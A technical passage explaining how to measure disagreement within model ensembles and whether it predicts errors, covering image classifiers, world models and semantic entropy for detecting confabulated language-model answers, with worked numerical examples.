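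One can also compare the members with one another instead of with an average. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from one prediction to another is the average extra log loss from using the second when outcomes follow the first. Averaging it over all ordered pairs of different members gives 0.457 nats for the split models. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Variance-Gated Ensembles* that this pairwise measure avoids estimating the entropy of the average, but that the computation it needs grows with the square of the ensemble size. An ensemble of 100 members has 9,900 ordered pairs.

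| Measure | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Largest value for three members and two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the rain probability | 0.06 | 0 | 0.222 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Vote entropy (nats) | 0.637 | 0 | 0.637 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.137 | 0 | 0.637 |
| Geometric spread (nats) | 0.164 | 0 | No limit |

The split models' disagreement is the highest possible for three models on a yes-or-no question when measured by votes, but only about a fifth of the maximum when measured by mutual information. Counting votes is right if users will see only "rain" or "dry", but it exaggerates the disagreement if they will see a probability.

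### Classes, units and ensemble size

Mutual information is at most log K for K classes, which is 0.69 nats for two classes and 6.9 for a thousand. A value of 0.5 nats is therefore close to the maximum on a yes-or-no question but far below it on a thousand-class image benchmark. The summed variance is at most (K − 1)/K, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.75 for the four El Niño phases. McAfee and Barnes measure outcome uncertainty in nats and disagreement by variance, and sensibly don't compare the sizes of the two.

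Dividing disagreement by its maximum puts every task on a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum also depends on the number of members, since three models can't split their votes evenly between two labels or cover a thousand classes. *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* divides vote entropy by the logarithm of the number of members, a value it reaches only when every member chooses a different label. Three members can't do that on a yes-or-no question, so their most even split scores only 0.58.

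Geometric spread and pairwise KL divergence have no maximum to divide by. Pairwise KL divergence grows without limit as one member's probability for an outcome approaches zero while another member still assigns it a high probability, so a single overconfident member can dominate the average over a test set. Geometric spread grows without limit only if, for every outcome, at least one member's probability approaches zero, for example when one member puts almost all its probability on rain and another puts almost all of it on dry weather.

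Dividing by the maximum can also hide disagreement that matters. Suppose half the members are certain that a photograph shows a husky and the other half are certain that it shows a malamute. The mutual information is 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for two classes but only a tenth of the maximum for a thousand, even though the user faces the same even choice between two breeds in both cases. Gillis and colleagues argue that disagreement among distant classes is irrelevant to deciding whether to trust a prediction. They propose a score based on the gap between the two leading classes and on how much the members vary on those two.

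Measured disagreement also depends on the units. The variance of an ensemble's temperature predictions is 3.24 times as large in Fahrenheit as in Celsius, and an entropy in bits is 1.44 times the same entropy in nats. Converting to a common unit removes these differences, but no conversion makes a variance in degrees comparable with a variance in dollars.

Larger ensembles tend to show more disagreement even if their members are no more varied. Each member pulls the mean towards itself, so the distances from the mean are too small, especially with few members. For S independent draws from the same population, the variance is on average (S − 1)/S of the population's variance. Multiplying by S/(S − 1) corrects this, and raises the variance for the split rain models from 0.06 to 0.09. Pairwise measures need no correction because they never compare a member with itself.

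The correction can change a comparison considerably. In the data of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, six Pythia language models of 14 million parameters each have a geometric spread of 0.039 nats per byte of text. Two Pythia models of 6.9 billion parameters each, trained on a deduplicated version of the text, have a spread of 0.012. The small models seem to disagree 3.3 times as much as the large ones, but the ratio falls to about 2 when the first figure is multiplied by 6/5 and the second by 2.

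For mutual information and geometric spread, the correction is an approximation that works best when the predictions are close together. It can produce impossible values for a single input, so it makes sense only for averages over many inputs. For example, if one of two members is certain of rain and the other of dry weather, their mutual information is 0.69 nats, which is already the maximum for two outcomes, and the correction doubles it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues add that the members of their ensembles are generally not independent draws from one population, so the justification for the correction does not strictly hold for those ensembles.

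### The spread-to-error ratio

Weather forecasters require the spread of an ensemble to match its typical error over many days. The ratio of the two expresses this requirement as one number:

spread-to-error ratio = √(average variance) / √(average squared error of the ensemble mean)

Both averages run over many inputs. A ratio below 1 means the members agree more closely than their accuracy warrants, and a ratio above 1 means their predictions are too spread out. The units cancel, so the ratio can be used to compare an ensemble that predicts temperatures with one that predicts prices.

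Suppose the ensemble's forecasts are again 18 and 24 degrees on each of two days, and the true temperatures are 20 and 31. The spread is 3 degrees on both days. The mean of 21 is off by 1 degree on the first day and 10 on the second, which gives a typical error of √50.5, or about 7.1 degrees. Dividing the spread by this error gives 0.42. Two days are too few to judge an ensemble, but the same ratio over a year would show serious overconfidence.

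The target ratio of spread to error is below 1 for small ensembles. If the truth behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the S members, the members' expected variance is (1 − 1/S) times the variance of that distribution, and the expected squared error of their mean is (1 + 1/S) times it. A perfect ensemble then has a ratio of about √((S − 1)/(S + 1)), which is 0.71 for three members and 0.98 for fifty.

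Applying the ratio to neural networks takes more care. Each run of a weather model is a possible course of the weather, so the spread of the runs should include the chance events that affect the outcome. A network trained to predict an average leaves those events out. If ten networks have learned perfectly that a coin is fair, they all predict 0.5 and their spread is zero. The outcome is always 0 or 1, so their squared error is 0.25 and the ratio is zero, even though the networks have nothing left to learn. For such an ensemble, the squared error should be compared with the total predicted variance, which is the variance the members predict for the outcome plus the variance between the members.

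In *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) trained many copies of several image classifiers and compared variance with squared error on individual images. The variance was that of the class probabilities across copies, summed over classes. The squared error was the squared distance between the averaged prediction and the correct answer, which gives probability 1 to the right class. The two were approximately equal for correctly classified images. On logarithmic scales, a straight line explained at least 97.7% of the variation in each of four combinations of network and dataset.

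On misclassified images, which can't be identified without labels, the variance underestimated the squared error. On correctly classified images, the two matched only in large networks. Chen and colleagues prove that this match follows if the networks are well calibrated, so a poorly calibrated ensemble may not show it.

### Loss per byte

Most language models process text as tokens, usually words or parts of words, and different models divide the same text differently. Suppose the spread of an ensemble totals 24 nats over a 1,200-byte passage. The spread is 0.08 nats per token if the models divide the passage into 300 tokens, and 0.10 if they divide it into 240. In both cases, it is 0.02 nats per byte.

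Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report losses and spreads per byte for this reason. In their main sample of recent web text, a token covered about 4.7 bytes for the Pythia models and 4.9 for the Delphi models. Tokenisation alone would therefore have thrown off a per-token comparison by about 5%. The difference can be much greater for code or for languages that are rare in the training text.

Measuring spread per byte still has limits. Averaging the probabilities of an ensemble's members still requires them to predict the same tokens. Models with different tokenisers may also hit a token limit at different points in a passage, so their scores can cover slightly different text. Spreads per byte are not directly comparable between Chinese and English, because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

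The models' overall loss affects the comparison even when the units match. The small Pythia models have a corrected spread of 0.047 nats per byte and the large pair 0.024, but the small models also have a higher average loss, 0.915 compared with 0.492. Part of that loss is unavoidable because text can't be predicted perfectly, and one of the estimates that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use puts this part at 0.334. By that estimate, the spread is 8.1% of the avoidable loss for the small models and 15.1% for the large ones, so the large models disagree less in absolute terms but more relative to their avoidable loss. These percentages depend on the estimate of the unavoidable loss, which is uncertain.

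### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must both be right on at least 80% of them, while two models with 50% accuracy can be right on entirely different questions. A low disagreement rate may therefore show only that the task is easy.

Chance-corrected agreement compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

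corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. A negative value means they agree less often than unrelated models would.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If their wrong answers are spread evenly across the three wrong options, they choose the same one a third of the time, which adds 0.33 percentage points and brings the expected agreement to about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 85%, the corrected agreement is (0.85 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.20.

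Two models that are each 60% accurate and agree on 60% of the questions have an expected agreement of 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 41.3%, and a corrected value of about 0.32. They disagree on 40% of the questions, compared with only 15% for the accurate pair, but they are the more similar pair after correcting for accuracy.

This calculation is the version of CAPA, Goel and colleagues' measure, for models that output only a label. CAPA builds on an older measure, error consistency, which counts two models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong. It therefore rates two models that always give different wrong answers as perfectly alike, while CAPA gives them a score of −0.5 on four-option questions.

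If probabilities are available, CAPA replaces the observed agreement with the chance that two answers drawn from the models' probabilities would match. This uses more information but changes what the measure means. If two identical models give 0.6 to the right answer on every yes-or-no question, their drawn answers would match 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. The expected agreement is also 52%, so their corrected value is zero even though their probabilities never differ. Variance, mutual information and geometric spread would all show that the two models are identical.

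Two models can have a positive corrected value without working alike, because questions vary in difficulty. Suppose both models always answer the easiest 80% of questions correctly, and on the rest each is right half the time, independently of the other. Each model is then 90% accurate overall. They agree on all the easy questions and a third of the hard ones, so their overall agreement is 86.7% and the corrected value is 0.29. The extra agreement comes entirely from the variation in difficulty. A fairer baseline would compare the pair with other models on the same questions.

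### Testing a disagreement score

Each of these measures is useful as a warning only if it tends to be higher where the ensemble is wrong. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) reports an early check of this, using a program that assigns a grammatical tag to each word. The normalised vote entropy averaged 0.25 for words the program tagged correctly and 0.66 for words it tagged wrongly. This gap is large, but a user who wants to catch errors also needs to know how much the two groups overlap, which averages don't show.

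The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) takes the overlap into account. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose an ensemble gives two wrong answers, with scores of 0.30 and 0.10, and three right ones, with scores of 0.20, 0.05 and 0. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

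AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so within one task it doesn't change when nats are converted to bits, scores are divided by log K or the ensemble-size correction is applied. A score can have a perfect AUROC and a poor spread-to-error ratio, since halving every spread changes the ratio but not the order. AUROC can be misleading when tasks are combined. If an evaluator combines a hard thousand-class task with an easy two-class task, raw mutual information may get a high AUROC mainly because it tends to be higher on the hard task.

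Most flagged answers can be right even when the AUROC is high. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the 1,000 most disputed answers include 80 of the wrong ones. Flagging those 1,000 catches 80% of the errors, but 92% of the flagged answers are right.

If errors vary in size, as with temperature predictions, evaluators can use a rank correlation instead. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if disagreement and error rank the inputs in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Weather forecasters warn that this correlation tends to be low even for a good ensemble, because the error in any single forecast depends partly on luck.

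Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the spread with an estimate of avoidable loss instead of the actual loss. They use a fixed reference model's predictions in place of the true probabilities and measure how far the members' predictions are from them. For the Qwen models, the reference is the largest model in the Qwen2.5 family. The estimate doesn't depend on which word happens to come next, but it misses any error that the reference shares with the members.

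The choice of error also affects the comparison. By the ambiguity decomposition, the members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the variance of the members' predictions, so it tends to correlate with the variance even if the variance gives no information about the ensemble's error. A test of whether disagreement predicts mistakes should use the error of the prediction people will rely on, which is usually the pooled one.

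The test closest to practical use measures accuracy after abstention. An evaluator ranks the inputs by disagreement, removes the most disputed ones and measures accuracy on the rest. If an ensemble answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 40 of its 100 errors are among the 100 most disputed questions, then abstaining on those questions raises accuracy from 90% to 93.3%. Abstaining on 100 random questions would leave it at about 90%, and a disagreement measure that ranked all 100 errors first would raise it to 100%. Repeating the calculation for different numbers of removed questions shows how accuracy changes as the ensemble abstains more often.

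Results of this kind need a comparison, on the same questions, with a score that takes less compute, such as the entropy of one model's prediction. If both scores lead to abstention on the same questions, there is no reason to train four more models to measure disagreement.

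## How well disagreement between trained networks predicts their mistakes

An evaluator needs the correct answers to compute an AUROC or the accuracy after abstention, but not to compute disagreement. It would therefore be very useful if disagreement also predicted how many mistakes a network makes on unlabelled data.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found in *Distributional Generalization* that the rate at which two trained networks disagree often predicts their error rate. They trained two networks of the same architecture on separate training sets of the same size until each fitted its own set perfectly, then compared their predictions on new inputs. If each network has an error rate of 10%, the two could disagree on anything from 0% of the inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same input. In the experiments, the disagreement rate nearly equalled the error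 rate across various training set sizes. The same was true of decision trees and of kernel support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the two networks don't need separate training sets. They trained pairs of image classifiers, mainly ResNet18 variants, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The two networks in a pair had the same settings but differed in their initial weights, the order of the training images, the images themselves, or both the images and the initial weights. Across pairs, the researchers varied settings such as network width and batch size, which changed the error rate slightly.

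Networks trained on identical images typically had an error rate between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate, although one would expect them to disagree much less often than they err. For networks trained on different images, the error rate was between 0.9 and 1 times the disagreement rate. These ratios roughly held even when the networks were trained on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and got about half of the test images wrong.

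Disagreement also tracked the small differences in error between settings. R², the share of the variation in error that a straight line explains, was generally above 0.85. Some of that comes from the large gap between networks trained with and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Within either group, R² was around 0.7.

Two networks can disagree exactly as often as each one errs, yet their disagreements may reveal only half of each network's errors. Suppose two equally accurate networks each err on 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions and disagree on 10%. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so each network's errors on the disputed questions make up 5% of the set. Its remaining errors, also 5% of the set, are on questions that both networks get wrong. Flagging the disputed questions would catch half of either network's errors, and half of that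 network's flagged answers would be right. Using disagreement to rank one network's answers by how likely they are to be wrong would give an AUROC of about 0.72. Adding more networks would give a finer score, but disagreement still wouldn't reveal the errors that all of them share.

### Why calibration makes error equal disagreement

Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks disagree more often than they err on many images, that the reverse is true on many others, and that the two kinds of image happen to balance. This rules out the simplest explanation for the equality, which is that every image is either so easy that all networks classify it correctly or so hard that they guess at random. Error and disagreement would then match on every image, because with ten classes a random guess is wrong 90% of the time and two random guesses differ 90% of the time.

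Jiang and colleagues attribute the balance to calibration. They treat the share of networks in a large ensemble that predict a class as the ensemble's probability for that class. The ensemble is calibrated if, for example, among all the images for which 80% of networks predict class 1, 80% are in class 1.

With two classes the proof is short. Take all the images for which a share q of the networks votes for class 1, and pick two networks at random. They disagree if the first votes for class 1 and the second doesn't, or the other way round:

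disagreement = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Now compare one randomly picked network with the true labels. Because the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of these images is in class 1, and the network gets those wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining share, 1 − q, is in the other class, and the network gets those wrong with probability q:

error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

For q = 0.8, the error rate and the disagreement rate are both 0.32. The same argument applies to every other value of q, so the totals over the whole dataset are also equal. If an ensemble is calibrated, the true labels are distributed like the votes of one more member, so comparing a member with the truth gives the same result as comparing it with another member. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of classes and show that calibration on average over the classes is enough.

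The error rate in this proof is that of a single network. A majority vote of the ensemble would choose class 1 for all the images with q = 0.8 and be wrong on only 20% of them, so in this case the disagreement rate would overestimate the ensemble's error rate.

Real ensembles are only roughly calibrated, so Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between error and disagreement can't be larger than the ensemble's calibration error. To calculate calibration error, they take the difference between the vote share and the true frequency at each confidence level, weight it by how often that level occurs, and add up the results. The results below are for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

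| What differs between the networks | Error | Disagreement | Gap | Calibration error (100 networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| Training images | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Initial weights | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.030 | 0.098 |
| Order of training images | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.033 | 0.101 |

Networks trained on the same images agree with one another slightly more often than they agree with the correct labels, so an evaluator who relies on their disagreement will underestimate their error. The gap between disagreement and error is larger where calibration is worse, as the theory predicts, but it is only about a third of the theory's upper bound.

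Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality follows from calibration, but not that deep ensembles should be calibrated. Their proof also concerns the average over many training runs, so it doesn't explain why a single pair of networks gives nearly the right answer in practice. This is surprising because an ensemble of two is very badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.42 to 0.46 in the same experiment. The disagreement rate must vary very little from pair to pair. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) adds that this line of work doesn't establish when independently trained models will agree.

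### When the votes are miscalibrated

Suppose again that 80% of the networks vote for class 1, but only 60% of the images are in class 1. A randomly chosen network gets the class 1 images wrong 20% of the time, which contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to the error. It gets the others wrong 80% of the time, which contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The error is now 0.44, but disagreement is still 0.32 because it depends only on the votes.

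Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a more extreme example, in which a model assigns 80% probability to a class that occurs only 30% of the time. The error is then 0.62, while the disagreement rate is again 0.32. Miscalibration can also make disagreement overestimate the error. If all the images were in class 1, for example, the error would be 0.2.

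An identity in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) locates the missing errors. For two classes, and with no assumption about calibration,

average error = rate at which both networks are wrong + ½ × disagreement rate

In the calibrated case, both networks are wrong on 16% of the images, and adding half the disagreement rate gives an average error rate of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. When only 60% of the images are in class 1, both are wrong on 28%, and the average error rate is 0.28 + 0.16 = 0.44. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the disagreement rate but not how often both networks are wrong. The claim that the disagreement rate equals the error rate therefore rests on an empirical assumption, which with two classes is that when one network errs, the other makes the same error half the time.

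Kirsch and Gal mainly object that calibration fails where people would most want to rely on it. They trained 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which also contains shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration got worse by all three of their measures as they included images on which the classifiers disagreed more. It was also worse overall on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10. On two further datasets, it again got worse as disagreement rose.

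To rely on the theorem, an evaluator therefore has to check calibration on the data in question, which requires labels. Kirsch and Gal point out that an evaluator with labels could count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted this point and added it as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

In one sense, the theorem also explains little. Kirsch and Gal show that the expected disagreement rate is just the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities imply. If an ensemble gives two classes probabilities of 80% and 20%, for example, those probabilities imply that an answer drawn from them will be wrong 32% of the time. If the probabilities are right, the implied error rate is right too, and this is true of any calibrated model, including a single network.

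Their experimental results are more favourable to disagreement than their argument is. As disagreement rose, test error rose almost linearly, and the gap between the two levelled off even though calibration kept getting worse. So the objection removes the guarantee, but disagreement remained a good indicator of error on both datasets, for reasons that the measured calibration doesn't explain.

### Data unlike the training data

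Evaluators most need to estimate error without labels when a network is given new kinds of data. Jiang and colleagues studied this case using PACS, a dataset of photographs, art images, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four.

For networks that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, error and disagreement were approximately equal, except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. The match was often worse for networks that started from random weights. This is surprising, because pretrained networks share many features from the start and might be expected to agree too much. Someone with unlabelled sketches and networks trained on photographs couldn't have known from the disagreement rate that it didn't match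 the error.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a pattern that doesn't require error and disagreement to be equal. For many kinds of distribution shift, plotting how often pairs of models agree on shifted data against how often they agree on familiar data gives points close to a straight line. When this happens, the individual models' accuracies on the two kinds of data tend to fall on a line with the same slope and intercept.

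This gives a way to estimate error. Suppose that pairs of models that disagree on 5% of ordinary photographs disagree on 12% of foggy ones, and that pairs that disagree on 10% of ordinary photographs disagree on 20% of foggy ones. The line through these points is

foggy = 1.6 × ordinary + 4 percentage points

A model with an error rate of 8% on ordinary photographs should then have one of about 16.8% on foggy photographs. The method needs labels only for the ordinary photographs. An evaluator can also check without labels whether the agreement points fall on a line, which partly answers the complaint about circularity, but must still assume that accuracy follows the same line.

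Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, tested the method on CIFAR images with artificial corruptions such as fog, blur and changed brightness, using all 171 pairs of 19 image classifiers. On 22 corrupted datasets where agreement followed a line closely, most of them with mild corruptions, the estimates were off by 0.6% to 3% on average. Across all the corruptions of CIFAR-10, including those where the line fitted poorly, the median error was about 8%.

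Schirmer and colleagues also tried measures that compare the models' full probabilities instead of their top choices. The best of these, the Hellinger distance, gave the most accurate estimates on 17 of the 22 datasets, but across all corruptions of CIFAR-10 it did worse than comparing top choices. With every measure, the linear relationships broke down as calibration error grew. They had expected this to affect the comparison of top choices less, since it doesn't use the probabilities, but it did not.

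Calibration on shifted data is still a problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests classifiers of satellite images with increasing amounts of cloud. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence using labelled clear images, did not help on cloudy ones. One model's calibration error was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Deep ensembles helped somewhat, but their calibration errors were still large. The assumption that such an ensemble's disagreement equals its error depends on good calibration, which these ensembles lacked.

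Agreement-on-the-line is one of several methods for estimating accuracy without labels, most of which use the outputs of a single model. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods, including agreement-on-the-line, on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods ranked models well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as photographs from new camera locations or of different groups of people. Earlier studies had relied heavily on artificial corruptions, so they probably overstated how well the methods would work in use. This conclusion is about the methods as a group rather than agreement in particular, but the results of Schirmer and colleagues come entirely from artificial corruptions and warrant the same caution.

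### What disagreement adds to one network's own uncertainty

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models distinguishes corrupted images from clean ones better than a single model's probabilities do. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, the Hellinger distance between models had an AUROC of 0.835, the rate at which their top choices differed had 0.795, and the usual baseline, a single model's probability for its top choice, had 0.829.

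Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, examined this overlap more directly. The usual argument for deep ensembles is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Abe and colleagues split the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

uncertainty of the average prediction = variance between members + average uncertainty of the members

They measure uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, which is the chance that two answers drawn from those probabilities differ. With two classes this is 2q(1 − q) again. The three weather models' rain probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give uncertainties of 0.18, 0.48 and 0.42, which average 0.36. Their mean forecast of 0.6 has an uncertainty of 0.48. The difference of 0.12 is the variance of the models' probabilities, summed over "rain" and "dry".

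Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five networks in each. The members disagreed more on shifted test images than on familiar ones. To test whether unfamiliarity itself causes disagreement, the researchers then compared only shifted and familiar images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain. The variance between members differed by at most a few percentage points or by an amount that was not statistically significant.

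Disagreement rises on shifted data because each network is individually unsure about more of the images. A user who already knows how unsure the individual networks are learns almost nothing from their disagreement about whether an image is familiar. This casts doubt on the common practice of treating the variance between members as epistemic uncertainty and the members' own uncertainty as aleatoric, because epistemic uncertainty should be greater on unfamiliar data.

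The failure seems specific to deep ensembles rather than a problem with comparing models in general. When Abe and colleagues used exact Bayesian inference, which weights all candidate models by how well they account for the data, the variance was higher on unfamiliar data even after the same correction. They point out that the members of a deep ensemble therefore shouldn't be treated as samples from the full range of plausible models.

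They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with a single wider network that was about equally accurate. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet18. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.77 on a newer set of similar photographs. Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet18, but the observed correlation was about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles. Images with high variance among the small networks were thus ones on which a larger network would also have helped.

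Disagreement can still predict mistakes, but one well-chosen network may provide much of the same information. The shifted images were fairly close to the training data, either new photographs of familiar classes or corrupted versions of old images, so the finding may not extend to cases like the digit classifier shown a shoe, where networks can be confident and still disagree.

### Using disagreement to limit the error

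Disagreement can also put an upper limit on the error, which is weaker than an estimate but doesn't require a calibrated ensemble. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) compares a network with a second, simpler model whose error has a proven upper limit. Whenever the network is wrong, either the second model is wrong too or the two disagree. If the second model is guaranteed to err on at most 10% of inputs and the two disagree on 4%, the network errs on at most 14%, plus a margin because the disagreement rate comes from a sample. The sample must come from the same distribution the guarantee covers, so the limit doesn't apply to shifted data.

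To set an upper limit on a network's error rate on shifted data, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) proposed training a critic, a classifier that agrees with the network on familiar data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. If the network has an error rate of 5% on familiar images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those and 20% of the new ones, disagreement has risen by 18 percentage points. The limit for the new images is then 5% + 18% = 23%, plus a sampling margin.

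An error is a disagreement between the network and the true labels, so if no classifier's disagreement with the network can rise by more than 18 points from the old data to the new, the network's error rate can't either. This holds only if training finds a critic that disagrees with the network at least as much as the true labels do. The method therefore assumes this about the critic instead of assuming calibration, and confirming it would again require labels.

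Recent work tries to make the critic more reliable. Mishra and Liu (*ODD*, 2025) note that some new images look just like familiar ones, so training pushes the critic to both agree and disagree on the same kind of image. They estimate where the familiar and new images overlap and correct for it. In their tests, this made the predicted errors more accurate, and the limits remained valid. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) deals with the loss function used to train the critic. With a poor loss function, the critic finds too little disagreement, so the limit is too low. The paper's alternative gave more reliable limits in experiments on 11 image benchmarks.

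### Errors in predicting the effects of actions

The dependence on familiar data also appears outside image classification. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after a sequence of actions, so that a planner can compare plans without carrying them out. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested whether disagreement between world models indicates when their predictions are wrong, by comparing their disagreement about future image features with the actual error. The ensemble had five members with different seeds, all using the same frozen image network to observe a simulated running robot.

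The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when a policy for the running task chose the actions. With random actions it was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080), so any relationship was very weak. In a follow-up, Vakalis varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either one departed further from the usual. A planner that searches widely will consider many unusual actions, and for those the ensemble's disagreement barely indicated which predictions were less accurate.

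Vakalis tried to improve the ranking by adding a second warning score that rises with distance from the training data. Giving the two scores equal weight helped slightly for these five models, but the same formula made the ranking worse when Vakalis applied it to two other families of world model.

| Rank correlation with error | TD-MPC2 models | LeWorldModel models |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
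| Disagreement and distance combined | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

Vakalis recommends disagreement as the default score and advises retesting any correction for each new family of models. On the same task, the default score's correlation with error is nearly twice as high for one family as for the other. Both tests pooled a range of starting situations and actions, so part of the correlation could come from disagreement and error both generally rising far from the training data. The score could still fail to predict error among those unusual cases.

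The networks can agree more as their predictions get worse. Vakalis found that the futures predicted by the original five models varied less than the real futures and drifted towards situations like those in the training data. Berger and colleagues (2026), whom Vakalis cites, report that disagreement in another type of world model can fall as the predicted motion gets further from the physical motion. This may be because the members' predictions all drift back to familiar situations, where they agree, while the robot does something else, but Vakalis's experiments don't establish this.

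## Disagreement between the answers of language models

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so it is easy to check whether two classifiers agree. Language models write free text, in which differently worded answers can mean the same thing. A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris", and a program that compares strings would count three different answers. Two answers can also contradict each other while differing by only one character, as in "The war ended in 1648" and "The war ended in 1658".

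A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One model can therefore give different answers to the same question, so researchers can compare repeated samples from one model as well as answers from different models. Repeated samples come from the same weights, so they show how much an answer depends on the random draws, but not whether a model trained on other data would have answered differently.

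### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the wording problem by computing entropy over meanings. The aim was to detect what the paper calls confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D.

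The method samples several answers to the same question from one model (ten in the main experiments) and groups them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that whenever either is true, the other must be too. The language model GPT-3.5 judges entailment from the question and the answers together, because an answer such as "Paris" doesn't state anything on its own. The program compares each new answer with the first answer in every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

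Finally, the method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and takes the entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) log P(group)

If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace them, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, in four wordings that occur three, two, one and one times. Three mean Sydney, in two wordings that occur twice and once. The entropy over the six wordings is 1.70 nats. The entropy over the two meanings, called the semantic entropy, is 0.61 nats, calculated from shares of 0.7 and 0.3. If all six wordings had meant Canberra, the entropy over wordings would still be 1.70 nats, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

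Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and mathematical word problems, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 30 combinations of model and task, its average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.790. The average was 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, and 0.698 for a method that showed the model its own sampled answers and asked whether the main one was true.

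The grouping step can introduce errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave only 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these compatible answers in separate groups and flagged a probable confabulation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that errors by the model that judges entailment carry over into the groups, especially when it is unclear whether two answers are equivalent.

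Long answers are even harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

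*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler version, which samples 25 whole passages and labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score is the entropy over the three labels. One weakness is that the score is also low when most passages don't mention the claim. If one passage supports a claim and the other 24 don't mention it, the score is only 0.17 nats out of a possible 1.10, even though a claim that appears in only one of 25 passages may well be invented.

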